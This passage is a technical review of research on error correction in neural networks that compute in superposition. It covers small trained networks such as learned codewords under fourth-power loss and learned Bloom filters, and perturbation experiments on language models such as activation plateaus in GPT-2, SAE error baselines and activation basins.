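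3. The weights from block i to block j belong to this circuit alone, so they can carry out its first layer exactly.
4. The next layer does the same in the opposite direction, from j to i, with the weights of the circuit's second layer.

Every ordered pair of blocks can hold a circuit, so (D/d)² circuits fit. For D = 4,096 and d = 8, that is 262,144 circuits, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the earlier example. The labels need D/d neurons for one block and about log₂(D/d) for the other, which brings the total width to 4,617. A circuit with L layers takes L + 2 layers of the large network, because loading the input and unloading the output take one layer each. For deep circuits of width 8, counting weights suggests that any design of the same size could hold at most about an eighth more circuits.

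Gibson tested an earlier version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a network of width 1,280. He later added a more compact way of encoding the labels, which should reduce that width to 1,159. He tested only one-layer circuits, but argues that this is enough because the output has the same format as the input, so the next layer can repeat the step.

The design fails as soon as two circuits are active. If one uses blocks 1 and 2 and the other uses blocks 3 and 4, then blocks 2 and 4 must both stay open. Block 4 then receives the correct signal from block 3, but also an equally large false signal from block 1, through the weights of a third circuit that uses blocks 1 and 4. With a single active circuit, though, exact blocking has a clear advantage over the rotation network, which failed by the fifth layer even in that case and with far fewer circuits in total. Gibson hopes the same error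 suppression will be useful for larger z, but he has no construction for it.

A commenter objected that the problem may be too easy when only one circuit is active. The rules let the designer choose how each circuit's input enters the large network, so the designer could send in a code that describes the circuit's weights. The large network would then only need to be a general-purpose emulator, and it would seem to contain a great many circuits although their descriptions were stored outside it. The commenter proposed a fixed input format instead, with the input vector and a short binary label for the circuit. Gibson agreed that the objection was a good argument against the set-up. He suggested considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the width of the network, but called this a "hacky fix".

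## Small trained networks: do error-correcting codes appear?

Training could produce error correction for two reasons. The task may penalize errors so heavily that a network does better by correcting them, or the learning process may favor solutions that tolerate errors even when other solutions fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, offers an argument that the second can happen.

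### Does learning favor programs that tolerate errors?

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings and gives more to a solution if many nearby settings work almost as well. Suppose a parameter w has its best value at 0. If the loss grows as w², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 span a range of 0.02. If it grows as w⁴, they span 0.2. The volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. After n examples, a solution's probability includes a factor of about n^(−λ), so if two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable.

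Daniel Murfet's post *Simple versus Short* (2024) applied this to programs. The program is the code of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer). A second machine reads and runs this code, and each time it looks up a symbol, it misreads it with a small probability w. If one misreading can change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w. The loss is roughly the square of that probability, so it grows as w². If it takes two misreadings to change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w², and the loss grows as w⁴.

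With a million examples, lowering λ from 1/2 to 1/4 multiplies a program's probability by about 1,000,000^(1/4) ≈ 32, ignoring constants. So two programs of the same length that fit the data equally well can have very different probabilities because one of them corrects errors as it runs.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) proved a version for many symbols at once. If d kinds of misreading can occur and the program still gives the right answer when any C of them do, λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). The bound covers only a chosen set of errors. That set has to exclude mistakes in the last step, which writes the answer, because nothing can correct them, just as no circuit can be more reliable than its output gate.

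The correcting mechanism also needs its own code. Suppose that tolerating single errors lowers the bound for 100 kinds of misreading from 50 to 25. If the mechanism adds 60 uncorrected kinds, they can contribute another 30, which raises the bound to 55, above the original 50.

A program can also tolerate errors without correcting them. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its code can be misread in 30 ways, and for 24 of them a single misreading never changes the answer on the six test inputs. Some of these 24 are harmless because the machine never uses the misread entry.

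This argument does not carry over directly to neural networks. *Simple versus Short* concerns Bayesian inference, whose relation to gradient descent is not well understood, and leaves open whether neural network training has the same preference. The errors also differ, since a misread symbol corresponds to a wrong weight, while interference is an error in the activations. Finally, a program can correct errors by running three times and taking a vote, which takes more time but does not raise λ. A neural network has a fixed number of layers and neurons, so any correction uses some that could have computed something else.

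One reader of the post conjectured that large networks run many short programs in superposition and constantly repair the data these programs work on. This may be true, but the theorem establishes much less.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Experiments on small networks can find three things that are easy to confuse. A *redundant code* spreads each feature over several neurons. A *denoising step* uses a nonlinear function to remove some of the error once. *Repeated correction* removes errors at several depths, so they stay small however many layers compute in between. A deep network in superposition may need repeated correction. A redundant code is not evidence of repeated correction, because a linear read-off passes errors on even when the code is redundant.

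The best-studied example is a small network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. They called this *compressed computation*. A fixed random matrix gave each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from the stream and added their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix read out the answers.

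The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Each active input takes a random value between −1 and 1, so the average square of its ReLU is 1/6. Ignoring half the inputs gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 inputs alike, which looked like computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues themselves had doubts, because they suspected the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

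Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, typically by 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. When the residual stream carries the inputs straight to the output, each one leaks a little into the others, and the neurons have to make up for the leak as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real task is

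y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

A simplified calculation shows how extra work can lower the loss. For positive inputs, the target is x + Mx, and 50 neurons can reproduce only 50 of its 100 independent directions. Without M, all directions are equally large, and losing any 50 of them gives a loss of 0.083. M enlarges some directions and shrinks others, so the network can keep the 50 largest. This reduces the loss to about 0.06, even if the network ignores M for negative inputs, and the reduction comes entirely from the leak.

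The experiments fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that while M was small, the loss fell almost in proportion to its size. With M set to zero, the network did no better than ignoring half the inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to 0.083 or above. This is evidence against Braun and colleagues' supposition that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space that M enlarges. Weights calculated from M alone, without training, gave a loss below 0.083, though not as low as the trained network's.

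Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers who compare a network's loss with a baseline should also check how the network achieves that loss. In this case, the network beat the baseline by exploiting a flaw in the task.

### Why the loss function matters

A commenter on the original post suggested three changes that might produce real superposition: outputs with more discrete values, a loss that penalizes large errors more, or a multi-step task whose later steps use many rough intermediate results. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) describes a network without the residual connection, trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

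| Errors | Average squared error | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on half the features, 0 on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on every feature | 0.56 | 0.32 |

A network that ignores half the features has a lower squared loss than one that makes an error of 0.75 on every feature, but a higher fourth-power loss.

A network that shares neurons well can do much better than 0.75. Suppose one feature is active with a value of 1, and the network passes it through 50 evenly spread directions. The output for that feature is then 0.5, and each of the other 99 outputs has an error of about 0.05. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the average squared loss from ignoring half the features, so sharing does not reduce the squared loss. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.06, because the 99 small errors add almost nothing.

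In the experiment, each of the 100 features was active 2% of the time. With squared loss, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. With fourth-power loss, it computed all 100 about equally well, and ignoring half of them would have made the loss about 28 times as high. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error almost evenly across the features.

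### The learned codewords

The weights from the inputs to the neurons fell into two groups, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two features share only about half a neuron on average. These codewords resemble the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, although their proof concerns ANDs of features that are present or absent, and this network computes graded values.

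Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature. They took the activation values that one feature produced on its codeword and placed them on the neurons of a second feature's codeword, which had the same length. In every case, the second feature had the largest output.

The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). The pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing the input weights. Replacing the trained output weights with it raised the loss by 15%, but a network trained from the start with its output weights constrained to this form was only 5% worse than the unconstrained one.

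Three numbers and a list of codewords therefore describe the whole network. The numbers are the large input weight, the small input weight and the output scale. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from this description, using either the learned codewords or their own.

| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Learned | 1.13 |
| Equal sharing of neurons, small overlaps | 1.12 |
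| Random, small overlaps | 1.36 |
| Equal sharing, overlaps left to chance | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps left to chance | 1.90 |

Small overlaps matter, but which codewords are used apparently does not. The trained network's remaining advantage comes from fine differences among its weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. For example, neurons that serve more features have smaller input weights, which explains about two-thirds of the variation among the large input weights.

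*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. It measured how many features can be active at once with a linear read-off still guaranteed to recover them all. This limit was one with squared loss, but with fourth-power loss it rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. Training with fourth-power loss made features share neurons, but the trained codes were only slightly better than untrained random ones, and their advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks grew.

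The codewords are far enough apart for an error-correcting code, but the trained network has no decoder to correct the errors. Two five-neuron codewords that share one neuron differ at eight positions, so a decoder that picked the nearest codeword could correct up to three errors. In the trained network, if one of a feature's five neurons fails and outputs 0, redundancy limits the loss to about a fifth of the linear read-off's value, but nothing restores what was lost.

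The ReLU doesn't help much either. When one feature is active at full strength, its small negative weights cancel a false input on another feature only if that input is below about 0.06. The network's inputs were exact, so training did not reward cancelling larger errors. The result is clear evidence that training can produce a redundant code, but the experiment didn't test whether training can also produce a way to remove inherited errors.

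### A learned Bloom filter

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, tests whether an item belongs to a set without storing the items. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Hash functions, which turn an item into apparently random numbers, assign a few positions to each item. Adding an item changes the bits at its positions to 1, and an item passes the test if all its bits are 1. As *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) notes in a study of attention heads, the filter never misses a member of the set but sometimes accepts an item that does not belong. Such a false positive occurs when other items have set all of its bits.

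For example, if 10 items each have five positions in a row of 100 bits, they fill about 40% of the row. An item outside the set then passes with a probability of about 0.4⁵, or 1%. With 200 bits and 10 positions per item, the row is still about 40% full, but the probability falls to 0.01%.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network with one hidden layer on a similar task. Each input contained a few tokens (words or word pieces), each with a random positive strength. The network had to give these tokens equal probability and all others none. The vocabulary had many more tokens than the network's residual stream had dimensions.

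The trained input weights again fell into two clusters, so that each token had a binary pattern over the neurons, like its positions in a Bloom filter. The output weights used exactly the same patterns. Gibson also built a network of this kind by hand, in which the neurons that belong to at least one active pattern start out with different values, because the tokens have different strengths and their patterns overlap. The hidden layer then brings these values to a common level c, which ReLUs can do by computing

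x − ReLU(x − c).

If c is 1, the values 1, 3 and 4 all become 1, and 0 stays 0. Each token's output then depends on how many of its neurons are on. The hidden layer of the trained network likewise mapped widely varying values into a narrow range.

The trained network also made the same kind of error as a Bloom filter. On most inputs, it split nearly all the probability almost equally among the correct tokens. On rare inputs, the active patterns happened to cover the whole pattern of an incorrect token, which then received about as much probability as each correct one. Tokens with one uncovered neuron received much less.

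This network has a redundant code and also a denoising step, which discards differences in strength among the neurons that are on. In the hand-built version, though, the step removes errors only above c, where it is flat. Below c it passes values on unchanged, including a small false value on a neuron that should be at 0. Other trained networks have the opposite kind of step. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses the term "error-correction mechanism" for an output ReLU with a learned bias, which removes negative interference and leaves positive values free to vary. In both cases the cleaned values go to the output, and no later layer computes with them.

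In Gibson's construction, the width grows only logarithmically as the acceptable error shrinks, whereas read-offs along nearly perpendicular directions need a width that grows as a power law. However, any failure in Gibson's construction is complete, because a false positive looks exactly like a correct token. Gibson cannot fully explain the trained network, in particular how evenly it divides the probability. There is also no evidence that language models produce their outputs this way.

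### ANDs that use every neuron

In the proofs of Hänni and colleagues, each feature connects to a small fraction of the neurons, so unrelated features rarely share a neuron. Trained networks may do the opposite. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks, usually with 1,000 neurons, on the universal-AND task, in which a linear read-off must produce the AND of every pair of inputs. There were 100 inputs, three of them active at a time.

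Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore form four groups. The table shows the output of a neuron in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active.

| First input | Second input | Both weights 0.1 | Only first weight 0.1 | Only second weight 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
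|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer groups, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other combinations of the same four groups give OR or XOR. A third active input disturbs every neuron, but the read-off averages over hundreds of neurons in most groups, so the disturbances largely cancel. According to Newgas, the squared error grows as s²/d for s active inputs and d neurons.

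Every neuron contributes to every AND, even when the network has enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own. One of Newgas's two explanations is that the dense design has a smaller error than the sparse one when few inputs are active and the network is very wide. That comparison is of little use for networks of this size, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons the formula for the sparse design connects each input to about two-thirds of the neurons, which is not sparse.

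Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights, is a more convincing explanation for redundancy. Ten weights of 0.1 have the same sum as one weight of 1, but their squares add up to 0.1 instead of 1. Training with weight decay therefore favors spreading each computation over many neurons, whether or not there are errors to correct. This makes redundancy in a trained network weak evidence of error correction.

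Newgas's networks averaged errors but never removed them. The inputs were exact and not in superposition, and nothing nonlinear followed the read-off. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the network learned similar read-offs, and the two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. With about 10 or more active inputs, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying the sum by 0.4.

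### A layer trained to remove noise

In January 2026, one of Hänni's co-authors described an experiment in which a network's task was to remove noise from a list of features. Two or three features had a value of 1 and the rest 0, plus a small amount of random noise. In the main example, 3,072 features passed through a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, so the layer had to use superposition.

The activation function was tanh(x)³, which is nearly flat around zero and levels off for large inputs. It turns 0.1 into 0.001 and 1.5 into 0.74, so a signal that was 15 times as large as the noise becomes about 750 times as large. The experiment also used a rebalanced loss, because nearly all the correct outputs are 0, and under ordinary squared loss a network does almost as well as possible by always returning 0.

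A comparison network with more neurons than features learned weights that took only five distinct values. In the network with superposition, the input weights were either near 0 or about 1.5 in size, but they scattered irregularly within each group. The proposed explanation is what physicists call frustration, where a system's constraints can't all be satisfied together. For example, three magnets in a triangle can't each point the opposite way from both of the others. Similarly, 3,072 features can't all be represented on 1,024 neurons without overlapping. Some pairs overlap more than others, and the weights shift slightly to compensate.

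Random patterns of large and small weights described the learned patterns well, so here too the exact code seems to matter little. There is therefore little reason to expect a correcting layer in a larger network to have orderly weights.

This is the closest any of these networks comes to the correcting layer in the proofs. But correcting errors was the task itself, so the experiment can't show whether a network would learn to correct errors to help it do some other task. The noise was also random and independent for each feature, unlike interference, and the analysis focused on the weights, not on how much noise the layer removed.

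### No trained example of repeated correction

All of these networks had a single hidden layer, so they had no errors from earlier layers to remove and could not have shown repeated correction. Judd and Munro's networks did learn to decode with an extra layer, but that layer corrected random misfires, and it did so only once.

The single-layer solutions would not work well if simply stacked. The network trained on fourth-power loss outputs only about 81% of the correct value for an active feature, because a weaker signal leaks less into the other 99 outputs. After five layers, the signal would fall to 35%. Each layer could multiply its input by 1.23 to restore the signal, but this would enlarge the leaked errors by the same factor. With stacked learned Bloom filters, a false positive would leave the first filter at the same strength as a correct token, so the next layer would treat it as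 correct.

Training might produce something better if the task required it. Of the commenter's three suggestions, experiments have tested discrete outputs and a harsher loss, but not a task whose later steps depend on many rough intermediate results. Testing that would require at least two narrow layers that both compute in superposition. The experiment would also have to measure whether errors shrink between those layers while the features remain, because a low final loss could have another cause, as it did in the original compressed-computation network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition would arise with several layers and bottlenecks.

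## Disturbing language models: small changes are absorbed

Language models have many more layers than the small trained networks, so they are a better place to look for repeated correction. Researchers can't measure a model's interference directly without a list of its features, but they can add an error deliberately and see how the later layers change it.

### The basic experiment

A researcher runs the model on a short text and records the residual stream at the last token after an early block. The researcher then replaces this activation with an altered one and runs the remaining blocks. They can measure how much the result differs from the original run by the distance between the two residual streams at a late layer, or by the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more.

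Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. To study direction alone, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the activation, which they call a norm-matched perturbation. If a is the activation, d is a chosen direction and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, then rotating by an angle α gives

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d⊥/|d⊥|.

Rotating an activation a by an angle α leaves its length |a| unchanged. The activation moves a distance of 2|a| sin(α/2), which is 17% of its length at 10° and 68% at 40°.

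Length matters because most transformer blocks rescale their input to a standard size before using it. Once an added vector dominates the activation, lengthening the vector hardly changes the rescaled input, so the block's output hardly changes either. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, encountered this problem when they first moved activations along straight lines. Far from the starting point, the model's layers just added a constant to the activation, which reveals nothing about how they treat activations of normal size.

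### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) used this experiment to test two predictions from the theory of computation in superposition. The first was that a network that corrects errors should absorb small changes to a real activation, and the second was that it should react sooner to a change along a feature than to one in a random direction.

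Researchers ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the activation after the first block. They did the same to artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The KL divergence from the model's original output barely changed for real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas it rose immediately for artificial ones. The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

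These plateaus are wide. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that an activation at this layer typically has a length of about 56, so a 40° rotation moves it by about 38. The activations of two unrelated texts are typically 40 to 50 apart. A random change can therefore be nearly as large as the difference between two unrelated texts and still have little effect.

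The second prediction also seemed to hold. Heimersheim and Mendel used the direction from one real activation toward another as a stand-in for a feature. This direction should involve only a few hundred features. The model reacted to smaller changes in this direction than toward an artificial activation. They explained both results by a threshold, like the one in Hänni and colleagues' correcting layer. In their account, a random change is spread too thinly over the features to cross the threshold, while a change toward another real activation is concentrated on fewer features.

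In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the post expressing less confidence in the second result because of a problem with the random directions.

### A misleading baseline

The choice of random directions had already caused confusion about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The sum never matches the activation exactly, and the difference is the SAE's reconstruction error.

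In March 2024, an interpretability researcher replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. Across two million tokens, the reconstructions caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when the researcher altered only one token, so errors building up over the text could not explain it. The researcher called the SAE errors "pathological" because SAEs seemed to lose exactly the information the model's predictions depended on.

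But the random points were isotropic, meaning the error was equally likely to point in any direction, and models respond to some directions far more than others. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a few directions in the middle of Gemma-2-2B carry most of the influence on the output. If only 100 out of 1,000 dimensions mattered, just a tenth of the squared length of isotropic noise would fall in them.

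Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared five kinds of direction.

| Direction | Matches the spread of real activations | Subtracts the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | No | No |
| From the original to an artificial activation | Yes | Yes |
| From the original to another real activation | Yes | Yes |
| From one artificial activation to another | Yes | No |
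| Between two other real activations | Yes | No |

They proposed the last two as better baselines. SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful against these. At the sixth layer, the errors had nearly the same effect as the baseline, although the match varied considerably between layers. The directions in the SAE's dictionary also looked less important. All of them affected the output more than isotropic noise did, but only those from some types of SAE had a larger effect than the better baseline.

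The subtraction matters because moving from an activation a toward another activation b also weakens a. The result is (1 − t)a + tb, so at t = 0.3 every feature of the original text has lost 30% of its strength. Lee and Heimersheim found that the output changes more along directions that subtract the original activation than along those that don't. When they left out the subtraction, real and artificial activations gave almost the same curves, so the second prediction lost most of its support.

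Heimersheim and Mendel's evidence for a difference between directions may still partly hold, because they also saw the difference with rotations, whereas Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight lines. A rotation uses only the part of a direction at right angles to the original activation, so subtracting that activation has no effect on the result.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the SAE error vector, and over 90% of its length, from the activation. SAE errors are therefore not random, and the better baseline does not imply that they are. Interference also depends on the input, so random directions are an imperfect substitute for either kind of error.

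### Regions with similar meanings

If each real activation has a plateau around it, the model's output should change little near both ends of a path between two activations and sharply somewhere in between. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's and measured how far the final layer's state was from its state for the first prompt.

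One pair of prompts described a house at the end of the street, one ending with "very" and the other with "in". These endings call for different next words, and the final layer stayed close to its first state before jumping to the second. When the prompts ended with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final layer changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that prompts with similar meanings share a stable region and dissimilar prompts lie in different ones. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from three pairs of each kind in the smallest model, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

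The curves show distance as a share of the total distance between the two end states, so a straight line means the path crosses no sharp boundary, not that the output changes a lot. It also means that differences within a region still reach the final layer, whereas a decoder that replaced every point in a region with the same codeword would erase them.

Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The boundaries were sharper in larger models, while untrained models had nearly straight curves. In OLMo, the boundaries sharpened during training, but this leveled off earlier in the model with one billion parameters than in the one with seven billion.

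The activation's length changes along a straight path. Halfway between two perpendicular activations of equal length, the activation is 29% shorter and its direction turns twice as fast as at the ends. This could make a jump look sharper, but it can't explain the whole effect, because untrained models also rescale their inputs and showed no jump.

Janiak and colleagues had seen similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used rotations and found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

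### Where plateaus arise

In 2025, Heimersheim and a co-author studied how plateaus develop across the 36 blocks of GPT-2 Large. They moved between prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded every later layer. With each block, the flat parts became flatter and the jump steeper. When they kept the number of blocks between the change and the measurement fixed, plateaus formed at every depth, though early blocks contributed more than late ones.

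Repeated thresholds would have this effect. The two-ReLU function g from the first section doubles differences around 0.5, so five passes would make the jump 32 times as steep.

To find the parts responsible, they froze one kind of block at a time, fixing its outputs at their average over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks made little difference, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to MLPs, from their own observations of newer models. The MLPs of GPT-2 Large were most sensitive to their input at the boundary, where more neurons switched on or off per unit of distance.

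Layer normalization, the step that rescales a block's input, was not necessary for the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 Large without it had almost the same ones. However, that version originally had layer normalization and was trained further to work without it, so a model that never had it might behave differently.

These results fit the proofs, in which nonlinear neurons correct errors, but they don't establish that the MLPs do so. Freezing the MLPs leaves little nonlinearity between the change and the output, so a plateau would probably disappear whether or not it served to correct errors.

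### Does a plateau mean error correction?

A model could have plateaus without correcting errors, but a weak response to most directions is not enough to produce one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones. Even in a weak direction, if later layers respond in proportion to a change, doubling the change doubles the distance at a late layer, with no flat stretch or jump. KL divergence is less useful for detecting plateaus, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change and so looks flat near zero even when the response is proportional. Comparing with artificial activations helps, because the same changes had an immediate effect on them.

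Saturation at the output may also contribute to the plateaus. If one next token is far ahead of the others, its probability stays close to 1 even when the last layer changes considerably. This can't explain every plateau, because they also appear in the distance between late-layer activations, before the model computes any probabilities. When Heimersheim and Mendel altered the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random directions disappeared, so that difference must arise in the layers between. Saturation of neurons inside the MLPs is not really a rival explanation to error correction, because a layer that corrects errors would also use the flat parts of its activation function.

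A disturbance can also shrink relative to the residual stream without any correction, because the stream usually grows from block to block. If the stream triples in length while the disturbance stays the same size, a disturbance that was 30% of the stream's length becomes 10%. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Growth alone could explain why the stream's direction returned toward its undisturbed course over later layers, but not why the absolute size of the disturbance along the added vector also decayed, roughly exponentially.

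Even this decay might not be correction, because later blocks could have moved the disturbance into other directions. The model clearly used some of the information before it faded. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences in an early layer, the model could identify the sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Chen and colleagues' rounding experiments are better evidence that blocks counteract an error, because they measured the whole error rather than only the part along one direction.

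#### Returning to normal activations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that normal activations may lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that later layers may push any activation that leaves this surface back onto it. This would not require the model to treat features individually, or even to represent them as fixed directions.

Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by replacing the active SAE features of a real activation with others that were about equally common. In a second version, they also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the rest. If later layers corrected each feature separately, both kinds should have plateaus like those of real activations. Both had weaker plateaus than real activations, although the second version came closer. This suggests that plateaus depend on how features combine,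 as the surface explanation predicts. It could also mean that SAE features differ from the features the model uses.

Finlayson and colleagues made a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. One kind of artificial activation they used had the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Natural activations usually grew moderately as they passed through a layer, while these artificial ones often shrank. Shrinking is surprising because, in thousands of dimensions, an unrelated update would be almost perpendicular to the activation and would lengthen it. When an activation shrank, the layer's update must have pointed partly against it. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated natural from artificial activations with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

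Over several layers, the growth of the artificial activations approached that of natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a return to the normal region. Error correction in the strict sense moves a state back toward the valid state it came from. The artificial activations did not come from any valid state, so the experiment can show a return to some normal state but not error correction in this sense. A decoder that always produced a codeword, but often the wrong one, would pass the same test.

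Finlayson and colleagues also measured how much several layers together stretch the distances between nearby points. They found a barrier of strong stretching between two natural activations, with a basin of weaker stretching on each side. Pairs of artificial activations generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996. With a single layer, the stretching around natural and artificial activations did not differ significantly. Like the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, the barriers seem to arise from several layers acting together.

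The barriers refine the explanation that later layers push activations back to the surface. That push alone would not keep two normal activations apart. Separate basins are more like a code, in which each valid state has its own surrounding region.

The basins also help to predict what a model will do, and the evidence comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its activations, and chose the strength so that each activation landed at the lowest point of the neighboring basin. On general web text, the most likely next token was then Chinese 77.9% of the time, a modest improvement over the 74.8% for the best fixed strength from a separate tuning set.

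#### Learned robustness

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that any competent model should have plateaus, with or without superposition, because the correct answer to a question rarely depends on small details of the prompt. If the same exam question follows different worked examples, the activations differ slightly but the answer should stay the same. A model that has learned this will ignore small changes around real activations, but there is no reason to expect the same around artificial ones. If the model also reads information along particular directions, it will react more to changes along them than to random changes.

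Heimersheim agreed that the results do not distinguish a model with superposition from one without it. But the commenter's argument explains why a model should be insensitive to small changes, not how its layers suppress them. Some mechanism must do this, and Heimersheim considered that a kind of error correction, whatever its origin.

The effects of training and model size don't distinguish feature-specific error correction from general robustness, because a better model should have sharper boundaries under either explanation. The basins don't distinguish them either, since a robust model could have a basin for each meaning even if it stored fewer features than dimensions. But feature-specific error correction also predicts that a model responds more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change along a mixture of two, and general robustness gives no obvious reason to expect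 that.

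## Disturbing language models: are feature directions treated differently?

If a model corrects errors feature by feature, each feature has its own threshold, so the model should respond less to a mixture of two features than to an equally large change along one of them. Suppose every threshold is 1, so that a change of size 1 along one feature reaches it. An even mixture of size 1 across two perpendicular features moves only 0.71 along each, so it has to grow to 1.41 before either feature reaches its threshold. In 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel guessed that a change along one SAE direction would leave the plateau sooner than a change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in June 2026.

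Comparing features with mixtures avoids much of the baseline problem from the previous section, because a mixture of two candidate features contains only those two directions, and the experiment measures the model's response to each separately.

### From breaking angles to an exponent

The experiment uses norm-matched rotations. The *breaking angle* for a direction is the smallest rotation toward it that moves the state at a late layer by more than a set threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this angle for each of two directions (α₁ and α₂) and for a range of mixtures of the two.

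They modeled the response to a change δ as

R(δ) = F(w₁|f₁·δ|^p + w₂|f₂·δ|^p + …),

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it, and F converts the sum into a distance at the late layer. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed level. If only two features matter, we can divide each part of the change by the size at which that direction breaks the plateau alone. The boundary is then

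x^p + y^p = 1, with x = sin α cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α sin φ / sin α₂.

Here α is the breaking angle of the mixture, and φ runs from 0° for the first direction to 90° for the second. The curve, a superellipse, is a quarter circle for p = 2 and bulges outward for larger p. As p goes to infinity, it approaches a square, the case of separate thresholds described above.

For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture of relative size r has x = y = r/√2, so it breaks the plateau at

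r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

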